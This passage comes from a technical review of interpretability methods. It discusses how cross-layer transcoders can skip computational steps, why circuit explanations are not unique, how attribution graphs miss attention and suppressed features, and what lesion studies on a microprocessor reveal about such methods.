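Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can happen with that extra freedom. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is. The first layer has four neurons:

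$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has a single neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a XOR b is true, either e or f equals 1. Likewise, if the XOR of the other pair is true, either g or h equals 1. The sum reaches 2 only when both XORs are true.

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e | f | g | h | i |
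|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition to complicate matters.

Lange and colleagues then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final answer at once. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. Each input that makes the expression true activates one feature, and each of the other 12 activates two or three.

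A per-layer transcoder can't take this shortcut, because only its second-layer features can write to the second layer's output. It also reconstructed everything perfectly. Its second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the whole expression was true, so it recovered both of the network's steps.

Since the CLT leaves no error, any graph drawn from it would have completeness and replacement scores of 1, the maximum. The graph would show the inputs driving the answer directly, but an intervention between the layers shows that this is wrong. On the input (1, −1, −1, 1), setting e to 0 after the first layer changes the network's answer from 1 to 0, because e + f + g + h is now only 1. The CLT's answer stays at 1, because none of its active features reads e.

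Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which breaks the link between two layers, to check whether a CLT has skipped a step. If the layers only strengthen the same feature, which is the case CLTs were designed for, breaking the link should leave the behaviour largely intact. If the later layer turns the earlier layer's output into something new, the behaviour should fail. It is also a warning sign if the two layers write in unrelated directions, as they do for e and i.

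### Why extra decoders cost so little

In a CLT's sparsity penalty, each feature's activity is multiplied by the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors of length $\rho$, the joined vector has length

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 + \rho^2 + \cdots + \rho^2} = \rho\sqrt{N}.$$

The penalty for writing to 16 layers is therefore four times the penalty for writing to one, whereas 16 separate features would incur 16 times the penalty. The same geometry lowers the penalty for the datapoint feature within a single layer, since its output has length $\sqrt{3}$, while the outputs of three separate features would have a total length of 3.

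The tanh makes the discount larger. If the quantity inside it is 2 for a feature with one decoder, the penalty is 0.964. A second decoder of the same length raises the quantity to 2.83 and the penalty to 0.993. That is an increase of 0.029, compared with 0.964 for adding a second feature.

CLTs that fix the number of active features don't penalize a feature for having additional decoders. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, additional decoders can even help a feature be kept, because the CLT ranks features by activity times total decoder length and keeps the highest.

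A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same thing, but this gives little protection against shortcuts in a CLT, because its dictionary is very large and inactive features don't add to the penalty. In the Boolean network, each of the five neurons is active on a quarter of the inputs, so copying them would take an average of 1.25 active features. A lookup table with one feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron fires would average only 0.75, so counting active features favours the table over the real mechanism. However, the CLT in the experiment averaged about two active features, so it had not reached the sparsest solution, and the penalty alone doesn't explain the form it took.

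### Whether the shortcut matters

The Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs, which are easy to memorize. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger problems, which would force a CLT to learn intermediate steps. If the Boolean network is extended from two XOR pairs to $n$, the step-by-step network needs $2n + 1$ neurons, while a lookup table needs an entry for each of the $2^n$ inputs that make the expression true. Ten pairs require 21 neurons or 1,024 table entries, and twenty pairs require 41 neurons or more than a million entries.

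But a CLT can store only the table's frequent combinations and compute the rest in steps. Olah's example shows that an input making up 5% of the data can get its own feature. Ordinary text contains many passages that recur word for word, such as software licences, so shortcuts are most likely in those passages. Lange and colleagues report preliminary signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 and Gemma 2.

Readers of an online version raised two objections about what faithfulness means. One reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this Boolean function, as the CLT in effect does, and asked why it matters which circuit a researcher looks at. Lange answered that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that the original solved it in two steps.

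Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The input (2, −1, 1, 1) is an example. The network's equations set e to 2 and the other three first-layer neurons to 0, so i is 1 and the network answers "true" even though c XOR d is false. An idealized table entry that fires only when $a - b + c - d$ exceeds 3.5 would not fire, because the total is 3. It would therefore follow the logic correctly but fail to predict the network's answer.

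Lange replied that faithfulness is the stronger requirement, since two circuits can give the same output for every input and still work differently, like the two multiplying models described earlier. The two positions are still similar, because setting e to 0 gives the second layer a combination of inputs that it would not otherwise receive with those values of a, b, c and d. A replacement that matched the original on unfamiliar inputs to each layer separately, not just to the whole network, would meet most of Lange's requirement.

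### Proposed remedies

Lange and colleagues had not tested any of their proposed remedies when they published them. The one they considered most promising is to add up the decoders' individual lengths, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers is $N$ times the penalty for writing to one, instead of $\sqrt{N}$ times.

Jakob Hansen, who had trained CLTs for the Qwen 3 models, then reported trying this. It made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread across the layers, and it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to choose. Hansen suggested that also penalizing the decoder lengths themselves might help.

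The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the earlier example, adding the two lengths raises the quantity inside the tanh from 2.83 to 4, and the penalty to 0.999. The second decoder then adds 0.035 instead of 0.029, still very little compared with the 0.964 that a second feature adds. Applying a tanh to each decoder separately would penalize the second decoder as much as a second feature, but it would also discourage features that really do persist across layers. However, Hansen's trial was informal, and the spread of active features is only an indirect sign of skipped steps.

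Another proposal is to let each feature write only to nearby layers, such as the next five. This would stop a feature from jumping across most of the model, but it would not fix the Boolean example, where the skipped step is in the next layer. Training would also take much less compute, because an 80-layer model would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240.

Researchers could also penalize uneven numbers of active features across layers, although Lange and colleagues warn that this might make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. Zhuo and colleagues went further with one of the CLTs they trained on Qwen3-8B, which activates exactly ten features in every layer. They compared it with their other CLTs on reconstruction and graph scores. The Boolean CLT would score perfectly on these measures despite skipping steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ten-feature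 CLT skips fewer steps than the others.

Their main CLT, which divides a fixed total of features among the layers, shows why an uneven spread is hard to interpret. The spread only partly matches how hard each layer is to reconstruct. Layer 16, in the part of the network that is hardest to reconstruct, received the most features, about 14. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received nearly as many, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Zhuo and colleagues connect the last two results with Lange's argument that early features can write to later layers with little added penalty.

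Rewarding features that track the activity of real neurons in their layer would be more direct. Jacobian matching might also work. When the Boolean expression is true, the second layer's output has a slope of 1 with respect to each of e, f, g and h, while the CLT's second layer has a slope of 0 because it never activates. The squared differences sum to 4, so the CLT would be penalized for the missing step. Neither Olah nor Lange and colleagues report applying Jacobian matching to a CLT.

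### Known neurons in a small language model

Hand-built networks are so simple that findings from them may not carry over to text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, study an intermediate case. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and kept only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP at each token. The MLP's output is therefore the sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron, and a perfect transcoder would recover those vectors.

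The transcoder was trained under favorable conditions, with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, and its reconstruction error was only about 1%. Each neuron was matched to the feature with the most similar output vector, and the cosine similarity averaged 0.709. The average was 0.465 for features from a sparse autoencoder, which isn't given the MLP's input. The transcoder still scored higher when the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity changed.

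A dictionary of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder had found much of the real structure. But 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is far from recovery even though the transcoder reproduces the layer's output almost perfectly. The average could combine many close matches with many misses, because missing a neuron that rarely fires adds little to the error. For a commercial model, nobody knows the right number of features, or whether a definite number exists.

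This test covers the units of a circuit but not the steps between them. Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons were active but had not decided in advance what those neurons should compute, so they still had to search for circuits by ablation.

### Several circuits for one network

More than one explanation may fit a network, even with complete access to it and no transcoder involved. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Méloux and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable in this sense. They used MLPs trained on Boolean functions and small enough to check every candidate explanation.

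*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that neither of two common strategies for explaining a network gave a unique answer. One strategy first finds a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour, and then works out what it computes. The other first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with no errors, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed tests of causal alignment, which compare interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

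One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1 computes AND if 1 stands for "true". If 1 stands for "false", the same neuron computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is true. The task fixes what the network's inputs and outputs mean, but not what the values in between mean.

A later series of online posts repeats the exercise with a network trained on XOR, which has two hidden layers of two neurons each. The third post, *poking and editing the circuits*, examines two subcircuits that earlier tests had failed to distinguish. Both gave the right answer on all four inputs, and adding noise or using much larger inputs, such as 10 in place of 1, did not settle which was the better explanation. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports that interventions inside the network did help to tell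 subcircuits apart, but it goes on to look for a more definite answer.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect large models to have many circuits for the same behaviour. Suppose 40 connections each add an amount between −1 and 1 to the score of an answer. These connections have about a trillion subsets, but every subset's total lies between −40 and 40. If we divide that range into 80,000 steps of 0.001, each step contains more than 13 million subsets on average. Many different subsets must therefore produce nearly the same score, and if the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in score don't change the answer. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour.

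There is some evidence of this in trained language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the problem persists in open Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on two-step questions. In one question, about *The Lion King*, the intermediate step is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity from when the model answered only the first step. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the answer.

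Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was relatively unsure of its answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs confirmation. It is plausible, because a narrow lead takes fewer neurons to overturn. If it holds, a successful intervention on a supernode in an attribution graph would provide the least evidence about that particular group of features when the model was nearly undecided beforehand.

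Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Two subsets of neurons might carry copies of the same signal, so two diagrams that name different neurons could describe the same steps. The Boolean CLT's error is different because its diagram omits a step that the network takes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does not settle whether circuits built from features are as non-unique as those built from a network's own components.

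Interventions can narrow the choice only if researchers restrict how an algorithm's variables may correspond to a network's activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated. Most studies avoid this by allowing only linear correspondences, on the assumption that models encode information linearly. In the Boolean network, the correspondence is certain because Lange and colleagues gave each value its own direction. In a language model, the transcoder's encoders supply the correspondence, so researchers who use those encoders to read intermediate steps are assuming part of what they are trying to test.

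## Language models in which the graph departs from the mechanism or misses it

Lange and colleagues knew that their CLT had skipped a step in the Boolean network because they had set the network's weights themselves. Nobody knows a trained language model's mechanism in advance, so researchers usually suspect a skipped step when two kinds of transcoder give different graphs of the same prompt, which is weaker evidence. They can be surer of some omissions that follow from how they build the graph.

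### Steps that a CLT merges

For the analogy prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, the graph from per-layer transcoders shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

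They also see a benefit in merging, because if the transcoder misses a single link in a long chain, the researcher cannot trace the path any further.

Erasing one of the two signals partway through the network would show whether they really strengthen each other. Suppose the Copenhagen and Denmark signals both start at 1, and each layer adds half of each signal's strength to the other. Both reach 1.5 after one layer and 2.25 after two. If the Denmark signal is erased after the first layer, the Copenhagen signal stays at 1.5, because the second layer has nothing to add. But a CLT feature that reads "Copenhagen" at the start and writes 0.5 to the first layer and 0.75 to the second would still bring it to 2.25. Without such a test, the evidence shows only that the two graphs differ. The per-layer transcoders may have split one persistent signal into an exchange that the model doesn't perform.

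Lange and colleagues looked for merging on a larger scale. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, an early open model, with 10,000 features per layer, of which around 12 to 15 were active. The first layer might simply need more features than the others, so they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one loss summed over all layers. This left the transcoders as free as the CLT to favour some layers over others, but they used about the same number of features in every layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had very few.

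That comparison is well matched, and it fits the argument that a CLT feature can write to additional layers with little extra penalty. But not all CLTs show this pattern. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues report that the number of active features generally rose with depth and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-8B peaked in the middle. One of them, which used JumpReLU and could distribute its features freely, ranged from 1.35 active features in one layer to 28.49 in layer 16. In their main CLT, layers between 5 and 27 that were harder to reconstruct received more features, with a correlation of 0.85. Some CLTs therefore have a crowded first layer, but the design does not require one. All of these CLTs have few active features in the final layers.

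Lange and colleagues then asked how much of an answer each layer accounts for in an attribution graph. They used two public replacements for Gemma 2 2B, a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders. Their text describes 60 prompts, divided equally among memorized passages, prompts written for the purpose and sentences from the internet, while the caption of the resulting plot gives 45. If $E_{\ell}$ is the set of positive edges leaving features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of an edge, the share due to layers 0 to $n$ is

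$$F(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{n}\sum_{e\in E_{\ell}} w_e}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\sum_{e\in E_{\ell}} w_e},$$

where $L$ is the last layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share grew roughly in a straight line. With the CLT, nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1, the first two in the network.

Some of that jump would appear even in a perfectly faithful CLT, because an edge from a CLT feature adds up everything the feature writes at every layer. Suppose ten layers of the original network each strengthen the same signal by 1. Per-layer transcoders represent this with ten features that contribute 1 each, so the curve climbs steadily. A CLT represents it with one early feature that contributes 10, so the curve jumps at once. Both describe the amplification correctly, but the curve can't distinguish this legitimate merging from the merging in the Boolean network, where the second layer turned its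 input into something new.

Still, if "nearly all" reflected the original model, the last 24 layers of Gemma 2 2B would do little except repeat and combine what the first two computed, which is hard to believe of a model that handles such varied prompts. Lange and colleagues call this evidence indirect and concede that they can't check it against a known circuit. The two replacements also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

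### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The sharpest disagreement is over how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in the MIT licence, a legal text attached to much free software. The licence grants the right to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies, and the model predicts "sell" with near certainty. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues compare how the two kinds of transcoder account for this prediction.

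In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features are active at the word "or". One promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" or "bake". Only "sell" is promoted by both groups. The verb features receive input from the verbs in the list and from features for legal and software contexts. The "sell" features depend on a larger circuit that recognizes "and/or" and software licences. They also receive direct input from words specific to this licence, which might be the memorized part. On this account, the model uses its ordinary grammar and adds a small correction from memory.

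The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell" and one that fires on every comma in the list. But these connect mostly to features in the first two layers, which either identify individual words or fire on almost everything. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. This graph suggests the model has stored the passage and looks up the next word.

If the model is using the grammar, it should handle a reworded licence sensibly, but if it is only retrieving the passage, its behaviour on slightly different text is unpredictable.

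To show that the verb features are general, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 passages containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features fired in the expected place in 11 of the passages with lists and in none of the others, so they are specific but miss nearly half of the lists they should respond to. Steering them by a modest factor of −0.7 changed the output from "sell" to "selling". Lange and colleagues then invented a licence with a similar list of verbs. The same features were active, and steering them again moved the predictions from the present tense to forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

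These results show that the features are not peculiar to the MIT licence. They are weaker evidence that the original model uses them as a step towards "sell". One of the two steered features is in layer 22 and the other is in layer 25, the last layer. A feature in the last layer directly affects the scores for the next word, so subtracting a vector that favours "sell" over "selling" will favour "selling" however the model arrived at its original answer. Steering these late features doesn't test the disputed, earlier part of the graph, which is whether the verbs in the list build up a general signal that the late MLPs then read.

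Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT may be right. The model might store the passage as a shallow lookup, in which case the per-layer transcoders show an intermediate step that the model doesn't perform.

Two considerations make the opposite conclusion more likely, without settling the question. Olah's toy network showed that training also pushes a per-layer transcoder to give a frequently repeated input its own feature, and the MIT licence is among the most frequently repeated texts. The per-layer transcoders found general grammar despite that pressure. Lange also mentioned in an online discussion that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, which ought to be the easiest, and that the group couldn't yet explain why, so a CLT's account of a memorized passage deserves less trust.

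Other results are also mixed. Lange and colleagues began their study after noticing that results that looked solid with per-layer transcoders often failed to replicate with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a CLT to study how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another, a task for which researchers had already published a circuit. The replication supports the view that CLTs can find real structure, but it also suggests that different tools may break up the same mechanism differently.

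### How to decide between two graphs

Neuroscientists have faced this problem too. Otchy and colleagues got opposite results from drugs and lesions when they tested whether the finches' song depends on Nif, so at least one method was misleading. They couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone, and needed a third kind of evidence, recordings from HVC, to explain it.

The graphs of the licence have the same gap. The CLT and the per-layer transcoders disagree about whether a general verb signal contributes to "sell", and both could be wrong about how the model produces that word, since both learned to imitate the same MLP outputs with as few active features as possible. Adding a third transcoder and taking a majority vote would not help much.

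Results can vary even between transcoders of the same kind. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to redirect rhymes in small open models by suppressing one group of rhyme features and injecting another. For the same rhyme in Qwen3-0.6B, the intervention multiplied the probability of the injected word by 33,860 with one cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and by 5.4 with another. Even after the larger increase, the word's probability was below 1%. Changing a single injected feature could also change the factor from 3.5 to 33,860, so much of the gap between the CLTs may come from which feature the search found.

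Jacopin tested whether these models hold a planned rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Interventions there did not change the rhyme, and almost the only position where they did was the last token before the rhyming word. The CLTs may have caused this result, or Jacopin's method of selecting features may have, since it favoured features that write a word directly. Jacopin therefore ran a test without any transcoder, replacing the model's entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with the stream from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so the line break has very little effect on the rhyme in these models.

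A similar experiment could decide the licence case. It would have to disturb the general verb signal in the original network, at a point after any early lookup and before the late MLPs:

1. Collect ordinary sentences with lists of verbs, none from licences, in pairs that differ only in the form of the verbs ("build, pack, and/or" against "building, packing, and/or"). At the word "or" in a middle layer, say layer 15, take the average difference between the two versions. This gives a direction for verb form that owes nothing to a transcoder.
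2. Run the model on the real licence. At the same word and layer, move the stream along that direction to the value it has for "-ing" lists, and let the later layers respond freely.
3. Measure how far the outputs of the later MLPs still favour "sell" over "selling". The model's final answer would be a poorer measure, because the altered vector also travels directly to the output.
4. Repeat the experiment on the invented licence, and with random directions of equal length.
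5. Make the same change in both local replacement models.

If the graph from per-layer transcoders is right, the late MLPs should shift towards "selling" on both licences. If the CLT graph is right, the late MLPs' push towards "sell" on the real licence comes from words processed in the first two layers, so changing the verb signal at layer 15 should hardly affect it. The invented licence tests whether the change works at all, since the model can't have memorized it. A shift on the invented licence but not on the real one would be strong evidence for the CLT graph.

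If the test showed no effect on the real licence, the researcher would have to repeat it with "publish" and "distribute" changed too, because attention heads above layer 15 could copy the verb form again from those words. One hemisphere restored the other in a similar way in some of Chen and colleagues' mice. A partial shift is also possible, and would mean that the per-layer transcoders captured a real step but gave it too large a share of the answer.

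Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many late features in per-layer transcoders closely copy single neurons. An easier preliminary check would be to test whether the two verb features do. If so, the original model has a neuron that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, and researchers can measure its activity on the licence directly.

### Why the model looked there

Attention causes a different kind of failure, in which the graph may be entirely accurate but leave out the interesting part. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally and, when sad, turns to "Aunt", where the text stops. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the answer, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared before. It doesn't explain why the model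 chose that word over any other in the text.

They noticed the gap because interpretability researchers already knew the mechanism. Many transformers have induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Here the current word is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph misses this mechanism because it takes the attention patterns as given.

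Haiku answers "B" when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to features that mark the text following "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further and found three "correct answer" features, which interventions showed were crucial. They say that on many prompts this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

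This failure follows from the method, which freezes attention, so proving it doesn't require a rival graph, unlike in the disputes over merged steps. It will affect any prompt on which the model's main task is to find the right position to attend to. The usual ablation tests also freeze attention, so they can't detect it.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. Before an attention head distributes its attention, it gives every earlier position a score. The score depends on the stream $x_q$ at the position doing the looking, called the query, and the stream $x_k$ at the position it might look at, called the key:

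$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

$W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$, plus a constant bias and an error, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with the bias or the error}.$$

Suppose the query has a single feature, "an aunt's name comes next", with activation 2. On "Sally", the key has two features, "a name" with activation 3 and "the name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 2. If the matrix links the query feature to these with strengths of 0.5 and 1, the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 7. Another name in the text, such as a neighbour's, has only the "a name" feature and scores 3. The head exponentiates the scores to convert them into shares of attention, so "Sally" receives about 98% of the attention that goes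 to the two names.

Knowing why a head attends to a token is useful only if that head matters for the answer, so Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge. This is very difficult in transcoder graphs because an edge between features several layers apart can run through any sequence of heads in between. With 20 heads in each of five layers, and the option of bypassing each layer, there are $21^5$ routes, or about four million. To avoid this, they replaced the transcoders in these graphs with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time.

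This repair removes the transcoder's main advantage, which is that edges through the MLPs are linear. Without that linearity, an edge may hold only for the prompt on which the researcher measured it. So although the repaired graph explains attention better, it may explain the MLPs worse.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with the titles before them. Later heads copy the name by combining two rules much like those in the example, a search for any name and a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, but only where the chosen heads read them as keys. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for aunts.

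The experiment had to cover about 3–10% of the model's heads to produce the effect. When the researchers froze the attention of all the others, covering fewer than half as many heads produced the same effect. Other heads had apparently been taking over, another instance of self-repair. The usual experiments would miss this because they freeze attention.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads always favoured correct answers, and did so more strongly when the text called for a choice. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and injecting them on A or C changed the model's answer. How the model recognized 1945 as correct remains unknown, because error nodes hide the inputs from the question.

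Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism in Haiku, which answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers drew on much the same features on the word "banana", which made the graph's ordinary edges puzzling. The answers differed in which attention heads carried the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one, only in these heads' query inputs, changed "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence of the more obvious mechanism, in which the model works out a banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question.

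The same heads helped check whether 18 + 5 is 23, again with no sign that the model first calculated the sum. A graph with frozen attention would have shown the "banana" features feeding a feature for plausible statements in one case and a feature for discordant statements in the other, and a reader could easily have inferred the wrong explanation.

The decomposition explains a head's scores but not how a high score at one position reduces the attention given to others. In the example, a second aunt who also scored 7 would cut Sally's share of the attention to about half without changing Sally's own score. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores at other positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also have not studied the role of word order, which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

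*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts. These parts could provide an independent check on the feature pairs.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model itself, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to few positions, then draws graphs with CLTs. To account for 90% of an average edge, the sparse model needs 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", the sparse model uses five heads where the ordinary one uses more than forty. These graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, so whether ordinary GPT-2 uses the same mechanism remains an open question.

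### Inputs that come from nowhere

A path ends when it reaches an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace Haiku's refusal of the disguised request for malicious software. In replications on open models, Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often stopped them from tracing the circuits they wanted.

A reader of the graph can at least see that its sources are unknown, and so has no reason to believe a false explanation. This failure still seriously limits the use of graphs to study attacks on a model, because people trying to get past a model's training tend to write the kind of strange prompt that produces these errors.

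Mistaken labels are harder to spot. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features against every problem from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, and they found many errors in the labels they had based on samples of ordinary text. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. That error would have left the lookup step out of the diagram. Features for something like harmful requests have no complete list of cases to check against, and they expect the confusion there to be worse.

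A feature's label can also be right in general but wrong on a particular prompt. Sparse dictionaries sometimes learn a broad feature that fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because those cities have features of their own. The graph for a prompt about New York would then lack the "US city" feature, and a reader might conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that New York is a US city.

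### Features that matter because they are off

An attribution graph shows only active features, but a model's answer can also depend on other features being suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it decline a question. When it recognizes a name, features for known people suppress these "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about somebody, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

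Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of the question and −4 from a feature for a familiar name. Its total input is −1, so its activation is 0 and it doesn't appear in the graph. Without the familiar name, its input would be 3 and the model might decline to answer. The graph would show the name promoting the answer but not suppressing the "can't answer" feature. More generally, Lindsey and colleagues point out that these graphs explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another.

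Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features active on either. This works well if the researcher already has an idea of what might have happened instead. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for those that a single ablation would activate.

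Looking at the connections between features across many prompts does not solve the problem. Most of those connections are interference, so researchers need to filter them, and one method of Ameisen and colleagues weights the connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by how strongly the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{filtered}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

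If a familiar name always suppresses the "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together. The average of their product is then zero, so the filter discards the connection.

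## Lesion and stimulation methods tried on systems already understood

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether a lesion study has led them to the right mechanism, because they have no independent account of how the brain performs the task. Some researchers have therefore tried the same methods on a computer chip that engineers fully understand, and on simulated networks small enough that every part can be disturbed. Their results bear on how much to trust an attribution graph that passes neuroscience's tests.

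### Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Commodore 64 home computer. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all of its roughly 3,500 transistors. They used the opening seconds of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in place of an animal's behaviours.

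"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that lesioned every transistor in a chip, one at a time, by forcing it to stay on. Each lesion was followed by a check of whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| Only one | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to simple parts, such as adders, that any program can use. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that one program may use an operation that another does not. If only Donkey Kong, of the three games tested, uses a certain operation before its first frame, damage to the part of the chip that performs it stops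 only Donkey Kong. A fourth game that needed the operation would also fail.

Donkey Kong does need those transistors to start, but inferring a transistor's job from the list of games that fail without it is a mistake. A researcher could make the same mistake with a feature. Removing it might spoil the output on one prompt and leave nine others intact because the feature does a general job that those nine prompts don't require.

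The experiment was also cruder than necessary. It held transistors on, which is more like stimulating a cell constantly than killing it, and holding them off might have produced a different list. The outcome measure was all or nothing, so a lesion that garbled later frames would have counted as harmless.

Other methods did not reveal the design either. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct connection with brightness. Jonas and Kording also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. With it they correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold data, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in the game Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

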